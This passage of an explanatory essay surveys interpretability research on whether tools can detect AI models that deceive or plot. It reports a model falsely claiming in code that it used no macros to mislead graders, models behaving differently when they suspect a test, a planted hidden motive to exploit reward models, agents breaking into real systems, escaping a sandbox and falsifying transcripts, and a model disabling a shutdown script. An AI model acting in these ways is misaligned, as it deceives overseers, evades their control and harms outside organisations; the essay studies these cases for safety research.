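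Later work found that a cross-layer transcoder, which can write directly to many later layers, may represent a chain of steps as several direct connections. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a toy model whose true computation is known, and finds that the usual penalty on active features can encourage it. It also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The Dallas result is fairly safe from this objection because the graph contained the middle step and the swap confirmed it. The absence of a middle step from a graph is weaker evidence, because the transcoder may have left out a step the model took.

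Tracing a model's circuits also takes a lot of labour. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and models that reason in writing may produce thousands of words. That May the company released tools for tracing open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

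### Turning an activation into words

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that takes much less compute, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, but it does not trace how the model reaches an answer.

Suppose researchers slightly increase one number in the residual stream at some middle layer. The numbers at the final layer will change too, both for that token and for later ones. If an increase of 0.01 in one number raises some final number by 0.02, the rate of change is 2. A Jacobian is the table of all such rates. The researchers calculate it for many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts and take the average:

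J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the residual stream of token t at the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream of the same or a later token t′ at the final layer. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and pass the result through the step that normally converts the final layer into scores for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a ranked list of words.

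An activation can affect the output for reasons specific to one text. Averaging removes those effects and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a particular output. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and treats a middle layer's activations as if they were already in the final layer's format. This works reasonably well in layers near the end of a model but poorly in earlier ones.

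In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lists are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When another model, Claude Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

### Swapping one thought for another

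Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, so researchers can swap one word for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

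The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the model's layers. If the direction for "ant" simply contained a bit of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The lens also picked up planned rhymes. After a first line ending in "night", it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model later ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". This result, from a newer model and a different method, supports the finding from Haiku.

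The lens's words account for little of the model's activity. About 25 of their directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never explain more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Yet they have a large effect on unspoken reasoning. The researchers represented the middle steps of 90 questions without using the lens, then split each representation into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it for the matching part of a new concept redirected 61 percent of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 percent, and only 6 percent when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers.

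They call this small part a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a limited amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers the lens a significant advance whether or not the comparison with the brain holds, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact.

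Outside researchers have reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, where the logit lens did better at every layer tested. The averages came from only 30 texts, but using 150 barely changed the result. The lens may need a more capable model, more text, or both.

*R-lens* improves the method by changing how researchers calculate the rates of change, which makes the lists from early layers clearer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined that change with another. They noticed that some tokens contribute very noisy rates to the average, so they sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad clusters. Their version, the J++ lens,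 finds unstated middle steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

### What the words leave out

"Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be active, but the list has no grammar to show how the model relates them. A single list could fit either a harmless request or a murder plot, as the neuron label "poison" could. The lens also shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. Some concepts may have no suitable word, and some lists make no sense to anyone.

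The lens also doesn't show how one word leads to the next. It can show 21 and then 42, but not whether the model doubled the number by working with rough sizes and last digits or in some other way. Researchers still need something like an attribution graph to find that out.

The larger omission is work that the model does without using the workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must also represent the language somewhere that the swap did not reach.

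In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It had to keep track of how many characters it had used to break its own lines in the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Changing the number changed the model's reply from 46 to 65, but the same change had no effect on where it broke its lines.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because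 it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

Nobody can yet predict whether a given task will use the workspace. The researchers' best guess is that models use it when a task requires combining information in a way specific to that task, and bypass it for routine work. They acknowledge that a harmful behaviour could also become routine if a model practised it enough.

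## Can the tools tell whether a model is plotting against people?

A tool for detecting plots can miss a model that is plotting or flag one that isn't. Suppose auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is plotting against people. Their tool flags half of the models that are plotting, roughly as often as circuit tracing found the planned word in a poem, and 1 percent of the models that aren't. If the tool flags the new model, the probability that it is plotting rises to about 85 percent, but if the tool doesn't, the probability falls only to about 5 percent.

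Researchers can also confirm a plot more easily than they can rule one out, because they can test a suspected plan by suppressing it, as they did with the rabbit rhyme. If they find no plan, they have nothing to suppress, and running the same tool again may miss a plan for the same reason the first run did.

False alarms become a bigger problem when a tool monitors a model in use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a plot, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the plots but also flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

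All these rates are illustrative. To measure the real rates, researchers would need examples of models that really are plotting and models that aren't, and nobody has such a collection. Instead, they use substitutes, such as harmful requests from users or models they have trained to hide something.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

Harmful requests are the easiest substitute, because a person can label them by reading them. A linear probe is about the simplest tool for detecting them. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total passes a threshold.

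In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared such probes with ones that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. They tested both on new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, and the autoencoder probes did worse. The team had expected the autoencoder features to help, because a probe on raw activations can pick up any accidental pattern in its training examples, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to that. These results led the team to cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

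In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for tasks such as spotting accidental patterns in a dataset, but simple methods did about as well.

A detector that takes little compute can work well even if nobody understands the model it is attached to. But it needs labelled examples, which nobody has for real plots, and people who know about it may be able to defeat it. James Henry, who builds probes, notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that Bailey and colleagues made one probe miss every case, though only with access to the probe or control over training. Yudkowsky gives much the same warning in item 27 of his list.

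### Turning an activation into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. It is the subject of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of features, and a natural language autoencoder rewrites it as a few paragraphs of text:

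1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives one activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor, a second copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads the description and produces an activation ĥ. It never sees h.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The finished versions score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

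This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score kept improving. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also tested the finished descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

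Some of that meaning is invented. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model is thinking, and claims about that can't be checked against a text.

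The descriptions have still led to discoveries, including one that nobody would have thought to train a probe for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model had inferred, long before it answered, that the user was really a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

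Another case from the same audit shows how easily an auditor could misread a description. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The descriptions included references to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool and relied more on its own result.

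A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like deliberate deception. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put a line in its program stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. Anyone who read the program could have seen that the line was false, but the motive appeared only in the descriptions, not in anything the model wrote.

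### When a model recognises the test

Auditors also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. According to Henry, the researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it voiced less suspicion and sometimes misbehaved. It did so in 0 to 5 percent of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9 percent under others. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

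The experiment showed that the original score of zero was misleading. The model's motives are less clear, because the results fit two explanations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and points out that even with steering the model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time.

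Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 often did not say that it suspected a test. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the description of one of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

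To measure how common this was, they described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any description mentioned a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted as suspicious, and both were about designing tests. More than 5 percent of responses counted as suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

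Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the right direction when they changed the circumstances. It rose when they steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them.

The blackmail test is the worrying exception, because the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the suspicion appeared in the tool's descriptions. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains some of this, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model had written it. The researchers advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

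### A hidden motive that researchers had planted

The best available test of whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden aim uses a model that was deliberately given one. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford paper that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the paper, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

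Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate this model with various sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

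This is encouraging, but a real audit would be harder. The verbalizer worked at a layer where earlier research had already found signs of the motive. Another verbalizer, trained on a later layer, described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The motive also came from written documents, and an agent that could search just the part of the training data containing them did well without looking inside the model. A model that developed a hostile aim by itself might not have learned it from any particular document.

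### Incidents outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four real cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the real internet by mistake. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software.

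Anthropic searched for such incidents by reading transcripts of what models had written and done. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

Explaining the incidents was harder. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. But the evidence around it clearly pointed to the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that, according to the assessment, as quoted by Security Affairs in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Interpretability is supposed to answer questions like whether the model believed what it wrote, and Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the investigation. To test whether the belief mattered in practice, the researchers used a simpler method that needs no access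 to activations. They edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked, so a sincere belief in the simulation would not have been much of an excuse.

Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a separate Anthropic inquiry, covers a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

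Investigators had less to work with after a break-in that July, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. By Henry's account, METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. METR's 91-page report does not mention activations or interpretability. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

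In a report that Henry quotes, OpenAI wrote that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running at the time.

### How much reliability to expect

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic a goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought recent progress had brought a breakthrough within reach, but worried that powerful AI might arrive first. 2027 is now a few weeks away, and none of the studies above measures what share of a real model's problems its tool catches.

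In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda wrote that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe, "with interpretability or otherwise". One of his main reasons is that proving a negative is hard, since it is unclear how much of a model researchers would have to explain before they could rule out a circuit for deception. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of interpretability research probably dead.

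The two forecasts are less opposed than they sound, because a tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still miss a superintelligent system that was hiding something. Nanda also thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, provided it makes different mistakes from the others. If two monitors each miss 20 percent of plots, only 4 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent do when they always miss the same plots.

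In December 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had turned to pragmatic interpretability over the past year, partly because of its own work on autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error, and felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now recommend choosing a test task that stands in for a real safety problem, and trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

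Some readers feared that short-term test tasks would distract from the work of understanding models. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a comment on the post that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by asking in advance what they will be good for. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Much of the field seemed to him to have given up on solving the problem.

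The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It warns in its post that test tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep checking whether a task still serves the real goal, and to change it if it doesn't. It also agrees that some of the field should do open-ended research. But it thinks such research already attracts more people than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, and that work on today's problems is more urgent if AGI may come soon.

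Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year, he wrote, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of incidents. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

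Lindsey says the work is also urgent because written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Gemini experiment was easy to resolve because the model had written down its confusion. If a future model doesn't write down such confusion, researchers will need to find it in the activations.
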